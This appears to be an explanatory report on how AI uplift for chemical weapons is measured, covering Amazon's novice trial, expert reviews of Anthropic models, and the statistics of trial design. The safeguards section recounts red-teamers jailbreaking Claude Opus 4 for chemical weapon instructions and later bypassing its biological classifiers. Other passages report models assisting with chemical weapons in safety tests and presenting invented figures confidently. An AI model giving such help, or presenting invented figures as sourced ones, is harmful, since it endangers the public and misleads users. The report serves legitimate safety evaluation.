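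Developers have tended to test chemistry more lightly than biology. One of Anthropic's earlier system cards gives chemical risks part of a page and biological risks about twelve pages. The developer of Beam, a new model, ran an uplift trial for biology in 2026, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its chemical assessment on a multiple-choice test, the chemistry part of WMDP. The report cautions that a high score does not demonstrate an ability to make weapons. Models had also outscored human experts on this test by 2025, when *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported scores of 43.3% for the experts and 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

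OpenAI and Google disclose little about chemistry in particular. OpenAI relies mainly on its biological tests for both fields, and Gupta and colleagues list no chemical trial by either company.

### Why results from biology do not carry over

A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker first exposes, whereas a chemical harms only those it reaches. The damage from a chemical attack therefore depends on how much the attacker makes, and someone who has made a small sample is still far from having a weapon that could kill many people. This is one reason Anthropic gives priority to biology.

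How much chemical weapons matter depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's main policy focuses on the most extreme harms, but the definition Anthropic uses for regulators includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths, according to the Mythos Preview system card. A chemical attack could kill that many people while killing far fewer than a pandemic would.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, restricts listed chemicals, and suppliers and governments watch for suspicious purchases. Advice from a model doesn't remove those controls. Limits on quantity are less effective in biology, because someone with the right skills can grow more of an organism from a small sample.

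A mistake with a very toxic chemical can injure the maker at once, whereas someone infected while working with a pathogen may not fall ill for days. A model's confident but wrong answer could therefore end a chemical project by harming the person who followed it. This risk might deter some people, though not those who are willing to die or don't understand the danger.

Researchers disagree about how high these barriers are. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that novices could misuse chemical knowledge without extensive laboratory infrastructure. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) argues that making chemical warfare agents takes expertise, controlled materials and specialised equipment that most non-state groups could not obtain. Both could be right, because crude poisons and military agents have very different requirements. The lone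 actor in Brent and McKelvey's historical case learned difficult chemistry to make an explosive rather than a chemical weapon.

The database of past plots fits this mixed picture. Plotters used a chemical in 214 of the 387 chemical plots (55%), and a biological agent in 23 of the 89 biological plots (26%). But only 11 of the chemical plots caused 100 or more casualties, about 3% of all chemical plots and 5% of those in which somebody used a chemical. Many plotters may not have been aiming for mass casualties, so these figures don't show how often serious attempts to cause them fail.

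### A controlled trial with novices

At least one public controlled trial has measured chemical uplift among novices. Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people to write attack plans in the four CBRN fields, including 137 in chemistry. The chemistry participants had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in it. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

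The trial had three groups. In chemistry, 47 people planned for six hours with a search engine, and 45 did so with a model. Another 45 used a search engine on the first day, then had four hours on a second day to improve their plans with the model. This let the team study writing a plan from scratch separately from refining an existing one.

Experts who did not know which plans involved the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and the chance of success. Other specialists, with backgrounds in terrorism, intelligence or policing, judged whether the attacker could carry out the practical steps without being caught. The team called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

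The model showed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for chemical or biological ones. For chemical weapons, it did not measurably improve the science in the plans, although the practical parts of revised plans did get better.

| Measure | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instruction rated equal to an expert's or better | 69% | 19% |
| Average chance of delivering the weapon, technical experts | 11% | 7% |
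| Average chance of delivering the weapon, operational experts | 23% | 25% |
| Average chance of mass casualties, technical experts | 11% | 2.6% |
| Average chance of mass casualties, operational experts | 19% | 19.6% |

All these figures are for plans written or revised with the model. The first row shows the difference between an impressive answer and real help. Experts rated the model's instruction highly far more often in chemistry than in biology, yet people who used it did not do measurably better in chemistry than people with a search engine. Model users may not have known how to use the advice, or much of it may have been available online.

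Operational experts gave the revised chemical plans an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans written with the model in a single day. Technical experts saw almost no difference (11% and 12%). Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the extra four hours could explain some or all of the improvement.

The experts' estimates of mass casualties are also doubtful. The technical experts thought delivery and mass casualties equally likely, which implies that almost any chemical attack that went ahead would hurt at least 100 people. In the historical database, about one in 20 such attacks did. The goal in the scenario was more ambitious than that of many real plotters, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

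The trial could have missed some kinds of help. Participants were assigned a substance to plan around, so the trial could not measure whether a model helps people choose one. Under its strict definition of material uplift, a moderate benefit could have gone uncounted. The trial also did not test practical skill, because nobody carried out a plan.

The model was probably not among the strongest available either. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study, with the same partner and the same radiological finding, but reports nearly 800 participants. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on the WMDP chemistry questions, below several models from 2025. On the virology test that Anthropic also uses, it scored 0.29, about half of Mythos 5's score. The trial is reasonable evidence that a mid-range model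 gave chemistry novices little scientific help on paper, but it doesn't show how much today's best models would help.

### What specialists found in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has tested stronger models, but with very few people. In April 2026, two specialists in defence against chemical weapons tried Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports only that their findings mirrored those of the biologists, who found the model very good at drawing together published work and weak at producing anything new.

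Two months later, chemists rated Mythos 5's help above the biologists' median, at or near the level of a specialist and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. According to Anthropic, the help was concentrated in a few areas, such as choosing between options, correcting known problems in established procedures, and planning logistics. The help with logistics fits the Amazon trial, in which the improvement was practical and not scientific.

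The same testers found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes, could not reliably write or check the standard notation for molecules, and gave different estimates when asked the same question again. It presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so users could tell them apart only by working them out independently. A trained chemist could do that but a novice usually could not, and a wrong quantity can be dangerous.

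Anthropic's own chemistry trial of Mythos 5 found significant uplift, which seems to conflict with Amazon's result. But Anthropic's participants had doctorates and a much better model, and either difference could explain the gap. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could also have changed the result considerably.

Anthropic reports that two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. The third expert may have asked about a harder problem, used the model less skilfully or applied a stricter standard. A median would hide a disagreement this large, and three ratings are too few to show which view is typical. MCNAIR criticises Anthropic for relying on so few chemistry experts.

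Chemistry also lacks automated tests like those Anthropic uses to track biological ability from one model to the next. If a new model became much better at chemistry but not at virology, Anthropic would have to rely on a handful of experts to notice.

### The dispute over what the safeguards covered

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its announcement discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but a footnote limited the new protections to biological weapons. Outside red-teamers soon announced that they had jailbroken the model and obtained instructions for a chemical weapon. They later acknowledged that they had missed this limit.

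The demonstration was therefore poor evidence about the biological classifiers, which were the main new protection. It showed that the model's other safeguards could fail on a chemical question, but not that the instructions would work or that a novice could have followed them without being hurt. The red-teamers later got past the biological classifiers too, after around 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the weakness they reported.

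Anthropic could reasonably focus on the threat it considered most serious, but it should have stated such an important limit in the main text. Many readers would have assumed that safeguards introduced in a discussion of four kinds of weapon covered all four.

Coverage of chemistry has since grown. By April 2026, Anthropic was monitoring for chemical risks and using classifiers to block the most serious chemical weapons content if it had no legitimate use. The classifiers did not cover dual-use chemistry, such as pesticide research. In June, Fable 5 went much further by diverting most chemistry requests to an older model.

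Constantin reported that Anthropic relaxed the biology restrictions in August but continued to block dual-use toxicology, the study of poisons. In its November announcement of Fable 5.2, the company described the safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology, which leaves unclear how much ordinary chemistry is still restricted.

A classifier is only one layer of protection, and the model's own refusals have had gaps in chemistry. In February 2026, NDTV reported that Anthropic had found instances of Claude Opus 4.6 assisting with chemical weapons development in safety tests. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its screen. These test results do not show that anyone got useful help.

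Public records of real misuse contain little about chemistry. Anthropic's September threat report covers biology and conventional weapons but has no separate category for chemical weapons. Chemical misuse may be rare among Claude's users, or the company may have found no case it wanted to publish.

### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose biological attacks failed, is also the best-known example of a wealthy private group that tried to make chemical weapons. It had thousands of followers, some with science degrees, and its assets are commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. It could pay full-time staff and build its own production site. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands, but it never produced chemical weapons on the scale its leaders wanted.

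Historians disagree about why the cult did not do more damage. Some emphasise the technical difficulty of producing a weapon reliably in large amounts, even with money and trained chemists. Others blame the organisation. Its leader interfered and demanded quick results, loyalty could count for more than competence, and secrecy kept the staff from seeking outside advice. The cult also prepared its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway in a hurry because it expected a police raid. On the second view, a better-run group with the same resources might have killed many more people.

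Poor management is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the failed biological programme had the same leader and drew on the same wealth as the chemical one. This suggests that chemical weapons were easier for the group to make, although the two programmes had different staff, which may also have affected the results.

The case is a poor guide to what a novice could do. The commentary *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* points out that Aum's members were not novices, and argues that people with some expertise and particular gaps in their knowledge are the greater concern. A chatbot could have given Aum's members the outside advice that secrecy denied them. It would have helped less with the problem of scale, which Mythos 5 could not solve for trained chemists in 2026, and not at all with an impatient leader or an approaching police raid.

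## Problems in measuring uplift

Published estimates of uplift differ widely. In the written study by Scale AI and SecureBio, access to models multiplied novices' odds of a right answer by 4.16. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models made novices an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Both studies included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models probably explain little of the gap. Estimates also depend on the comparison group, the outcome, the number of participants and whether the models had safeguards.

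### The comparison group

Suppose 6% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, 9% with the best open-weight model and 12% with a new closed model. Compared with the internet alone, the new model doubles the success rate, which measures how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do. Compared with the open-weight model, it raises the rate by only a third, and this smaller increase is what releasing the new model would add.

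Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change. If five successive models each raised the success rate by 15%, the rate would roughly double (1.15^5 = 2.01), although no single step would look alarming. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, one of whom called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem.

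Keeping AI out of an internet-only group is also getting harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Active Site blocked all the AI tools it knew of, including search summaries, on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools to help them study, though excluding these four did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid Google's AI summaries and logged all use of their own platform, but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, control participants might also use commercial chatbots "after hours".

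Such cheating makes uplift look smaller than it is. In the example above, if a fifth of the internet group used the new closed model, that group's success rate would rise from 6% to 7.2%, and the apparent risk ratio would fall from 2 to 1.67.

### What counts as success

Quiz scores, graded plans and finished laboratory work measure different things, so a model could greatly improve a novice's quiz score without helping them much in the laboratory.

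Even within one trial, the choice of measure can decide the result. In Amazon's trial of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues checked whether the model had given participants technical instruction. They counted a conversation if one of the model's answers contained both an instructional word, such as "procedure", and a technical one, such as "gram". An ordinary chemistry lesson would probably have met this standard. At least 96% of the plans passed in every field, against a threshold of 70%, so the check could not separate radiological weapons, where the trial found material uplift, from the other fields, where it did not.

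Their definition of material uplift was much stricter. It required an improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, which for an estimated probability means 10 percentage points. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 2% to 11% would not have met this standard, despite making them more than five times as likely.

Even laboratory results depend on where researchers set the threshold for success. After its trial, Active Site lowered the amount of harmless virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received only small amounts of a starting material. The team did this before it knew which participants had used models, so it could not have chosen the new target to favour one group. But a different target would still have given different success rates for the same samples.

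### Statistical power

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 comes from testing at the two-sided 5% level, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect.

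If a model raises the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, to detect the difference (7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 353). Detecting a smaller rise, from 9% to 12%, as in the comparison with an open-weight model, would take about 1,600 people in each group.

Active Site's trial had enough participants (153) to detect the difference it expected, between success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that, at this rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%. Its chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 was about 75%.

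"No significant difference" does not mean "no effect". A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If chance would do so quite often, the result is not significant, but a real effect could have produced the same data. The confidence interval shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data, and Active Site's included both no effect and a doubling.

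Most uplift studies are too small to detect a doubling from such a low base. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies from several fields with their interviewees, and the median number of participants was 110. Cost is one obstacle to larger studies. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and a version with 700 people would cost nearly $9 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants.

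Requiring a result to pass several tests further reduces a study's power to detect a real effect. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved both new plans and revised ones, and they adjusted for the number of measures they tested. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, a real effect would pass both only 64% of the time. These requirements reduce false positives, but they also make a finding of "no material uplift" weaker evidence that the model gave no real help.

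### Uplift with safeguards

Many trials give participants a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, whereas most people have to get past them. A simple formula connects the two situations. Let p be the success rate with the internet alone, R the risk ratio with an unguarded model, and b the share of users who get past the safeguards. Those users succeed at a rate of pR. If the blocked users do exactly as well as people with only the internet, they succeed at a rate of p. Averaging the two groups and dividing by p gives:

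overall uplift = [b × pR + (1 − b) × p] ÷ p = 1 + b(R − 1)

Overall uplift would be 1 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 1.21 if R is 1.42, as Active Site estimates, and half of users get past the safeguards. The safeguards would then halve the gain, from 42% to 21%.

Putting R = 4.16 and b = 0.9 into the formula gives 1 + 0.9 × 3.16 = 3.84, but this figure is much less meaningful than it looks. The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Using the corresponding ratio of accuracies, about 3.5, would reduce the result to 3.25. Both ratios also measure only accuracy on questions, and someone who gets 3.5 times as many answers right is not necessarily 3.5 times as likely to complete a project, because a single wrong answer might ruin it.

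Multiplying by b also counts the safeguards twice. Participants in that study used models that could refuse, so 4.16 already reflects any help they lost to refusals. Nobody measured b either. Its value of 0.9 resembles the study's figure of 89.6%, which does not count successful jailbreaks.

Even with better numbers, the formula leaves out several things that matter:

- **Worse answers.** A jailbreak may reduce the quality of the model's help. If it removed a quarter of the benefit, R would fall from 1.42 to about 1.32, and overall uplift from 1.21 to 1.16.
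- **Other models.** Blocked users can go elsewhere. If they all switched to an open-weight model with a risk ratio of 1.3, overall uplift would be 1.36, and the safeguards would have prevented very little.
- **Differences between users.** People who can get past safeguards may also be better at the task. Suppose half of novices have a 10% chance of success with the internet alone and the other half a 2% chance. If only the more able half get past the safeguards, overall uplift is 1.35, not 1.21.
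- **Detection.** Suppose monitoring led the authorities to stop a fifth of all the people who tried to use the model. Overall uplift would be 0.8 × 1.21, or 0.97, so these people would do slightly worse than if they had used only the internet. A ban alone would have a smaller effect, because the person could carry on without the model.
- **The number of attempts.** The formula describes a success rate. If access to the model also led 50% more people to try, the number of successes would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

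Blocked users might also do worse than people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible but misleading answer can deter misuse better than a refusal, because the user wastes time on it instead of looking elsewhere. But such answers would also mislead students and researchers whom the safeguards wrongly flagged.

A trial could measure the effect of safeguards most directly by randomly assigning novices to a guarded model, the same model under a jailbreak, or the internet alone. None of the trials by Active Site, Scale AI and SecureBio, Los Alamos or Amazon did this. Amazon came closest in one respect, because after finding uplift for radiological weapons it trained the model further, updated its content filters and tested it again. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds, but they give no figures for the retest in their main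 text. Comparing the model before and after these changes also doesn't show what would happen if users jailbroke the improved model.

A trial comparing novices who use a guarded model, an unguarded model or the internet would be hard to run safely, because safe tasks rarely trigger safeguards. Researchers could make a model refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did to measure the jailbreak tax, then record how many novices got past the refusals and how well they did afterwards. The trial would need many participants, because the difference between the guarded and unguarded models is likely to be smaller than the difference between the unguarded model and the internet.

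### Changing models and changing users

Trials take months, and the models available to participants can change during that time. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. As a result, neither trial measured the effect of one fixed model.

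Some changes to a model are harder to notice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests after the researcher's team started planning its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a model changes for every participant during the experiment, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. If it changes for only some participants, the comparison may be misleading.

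The results also go out of date quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the paper in February 2026. By December 2026, even the newest model its participants had used was more than 15 months old. A small effect measured in 2025 is weak evidence about the models people use now.

Users can also get better at using models. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model at first, but possibly much more after six months of learning to use it. A trial normally measures what people can do with a model today, whereas a developer deciding on a release needs to know what they might do with it over the next few years. Teaching participants to use models well would bring the trial closer to what the developer needs to know, but the results would then apply less well to ordinary novices.

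### Safe tasks and law-abiding volunteers

No ethical trial can ask people to make a real weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which argues for measuring how much models increase people's ability to cause harm, lists the ethical limits on live trials among the main difficulties. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and must judge how similar those skills are. Active Site deliberately chose tasks whose materials did not fit together, which made the trial safer but meant it did not test the work of connecting the steps.

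A good task also has to be hard enough for a model's help to make a difference, and the one at Los Alamos was not. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. Such obstacles would make a difference between groups easier to detect, but they could also distort it. For example, a model might be unusually good or bad at spotting a mislabelled sample, a problem that a real attacker might never face.

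A trial also covers only the routes to a weapon that the researchers chose. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. An attacker, unlike a trial participant, can choose the route on which a model helps most.

The participants are not criminals, and researchers can only partly imitate a criminal's motives. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a profile, about a page long, of the imagined attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable results. Volunteers who role-play an attacker may differ from real attackers in skill, patience and willingness to take risks.

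Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. A determined attacker would have more reason to persist. That persistence might help them get more out of a model, or succeed without one, so the effect on measured uplift is unclear.

Larger rewards for success would make participants try harder, but they would also give the control group a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues note. The money might also attract unusual participants.

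### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were published and four were under review. Researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. The true share of unpublished studies may be higher, because only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, although the team had repeatedly contacted others.

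Unpublished studies could bias the public evidence in either direction. A developer might withhold an alarming result because publishing it would help attackers or damage the company. It might also leave a trial unpublished because it found no uplift. Without a public list of the trials that have started, outsiders can't tell which is more common.

Published results can be hard to interpret too. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned an attack. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan could help someone write such a plan. But publishing the number of participants, the time they had and the spread of their scores would rarely help an attacker.

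Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, because a finding of high uplift can delay a release or make it more expensive. Amazon's staff helped to set the thresholds, ran the trial with a consultancy and reported that the improved model passed. The company did publish a result that counted against its model, and the graders did not know which plans had involved the model, but outsiders still have to trust Amazon's report of the successful retest.

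Independent trials often depend on developers too. Active Site received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The forum and another funder each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies also helped design and run the study. The funders had no authority over the design, and Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began and published its analysis code. These safeguards limit how far anyone could have steered the result. Some cooperation is hard to avoid, because only the developer can provide a closed model without its classifiers.

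Incentives can favour high estimates as well as low ones. Scale AI sells tests to developers, and biosecurity organisations may attract more attention and funding if the risk looks serious. These interests don't make any particular result wrong, but they are a good reason to want trials whose organisers have no stake in the result.

### Proposals for better trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Most would be uncontroversial in medicine. The guidelines include fixing the model version, checking whether participants follow the rules, and reporting an effect's size and uncertainty, not only whether it is statistically significant.

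The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05, to reduce false positives. A false positive is the worse mistake for many scientific questions, but this recommendation is harder to accept for weapons, where missing a real effect could be much worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. At the 0.005 level, detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% with 80% power would take about 600 people in each group, compared with 350 at 0.05. With the stricter level, a trial with 350 in each group would miss the doubling about half the time, which could give false reassurance if people treat a non-significant result as evidence of safety.

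Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather observe participants closely and record where a model helps or misleads them. This can reveal how uplift happens, which a success rate cannot. But random assignment is partly meant to deal with variation between people, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether participants would have solved the same problems without the model.

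They also suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the group with access to the model. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the trial can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. That is probably too few, because if each person had a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 would have no successes about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require about 300 people.

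Several proposals would spread the cost of uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested shared libraries of tasks, common rules for choosing comparison groups, and guaranteed access to fixed versions of models. Shared tasks would make trials easier to compare, but developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and the results would then overstate what the models could do on other tasks. Developers would also have to agree to keep fixed versions available.

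Another suggestion was to use staggered product launches as natural experiments, comparing people who get a model early with those who get it later. This could work for office tasks, where employers already measure output, but it would be of little use for weapons, because successes are extremely rare and people hide their attempts.

To address secrecy, the interviewees proposed giving full details to vetted experts and a safer summary to everyone else. Someone outside the company could then check the work, although the public would still have to trust whoever chose the experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a simpler recommendation, that developers state what size of effect their trial was too small to detect. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing dangerous.

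Gupta and colleagues recommend setting thresholds before a trial and measuring help with new plans separately from help with existing ones. Because expert time is expensive, they suggest having AI models grade first and experts check the scores. But an AI grader might give a plan a high score because it sounds plausible, as automated judges of jailbreaks often do, and seeing that score first might influence the experts.

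None of this would make trials fast enough to test every new model, and governments must meanwhile decide what to require of developers. The International AI Safety Report, which Gupta and colleagues cite, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Paskov and colleagues recommend basing decisions on several studies with different designs, and adding forecasts and scenarios when models change faster than researchers can test them.

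Better benchmarks could provide some evidence between trials. Brent and McKelvey want tests of whether a model can guide someone through every element a technical project needs to succeed. Such tests would cover more of a project than separate quiz questions do, but they would still measure the model's guidance and not whether a novice could follow it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or a few large trials, possibly through a consortium, to find out exactly where models help people, and then turning those points into a benchmark for any new model. This would tie the benchmark to what real novices found difficult, but that link could weaken as models improve. If the 2025 models mainly failed to help novices because their advice was wrong, a benchmark built on those failures would show when the advice became correct, but not which obstacle would stop novices next.
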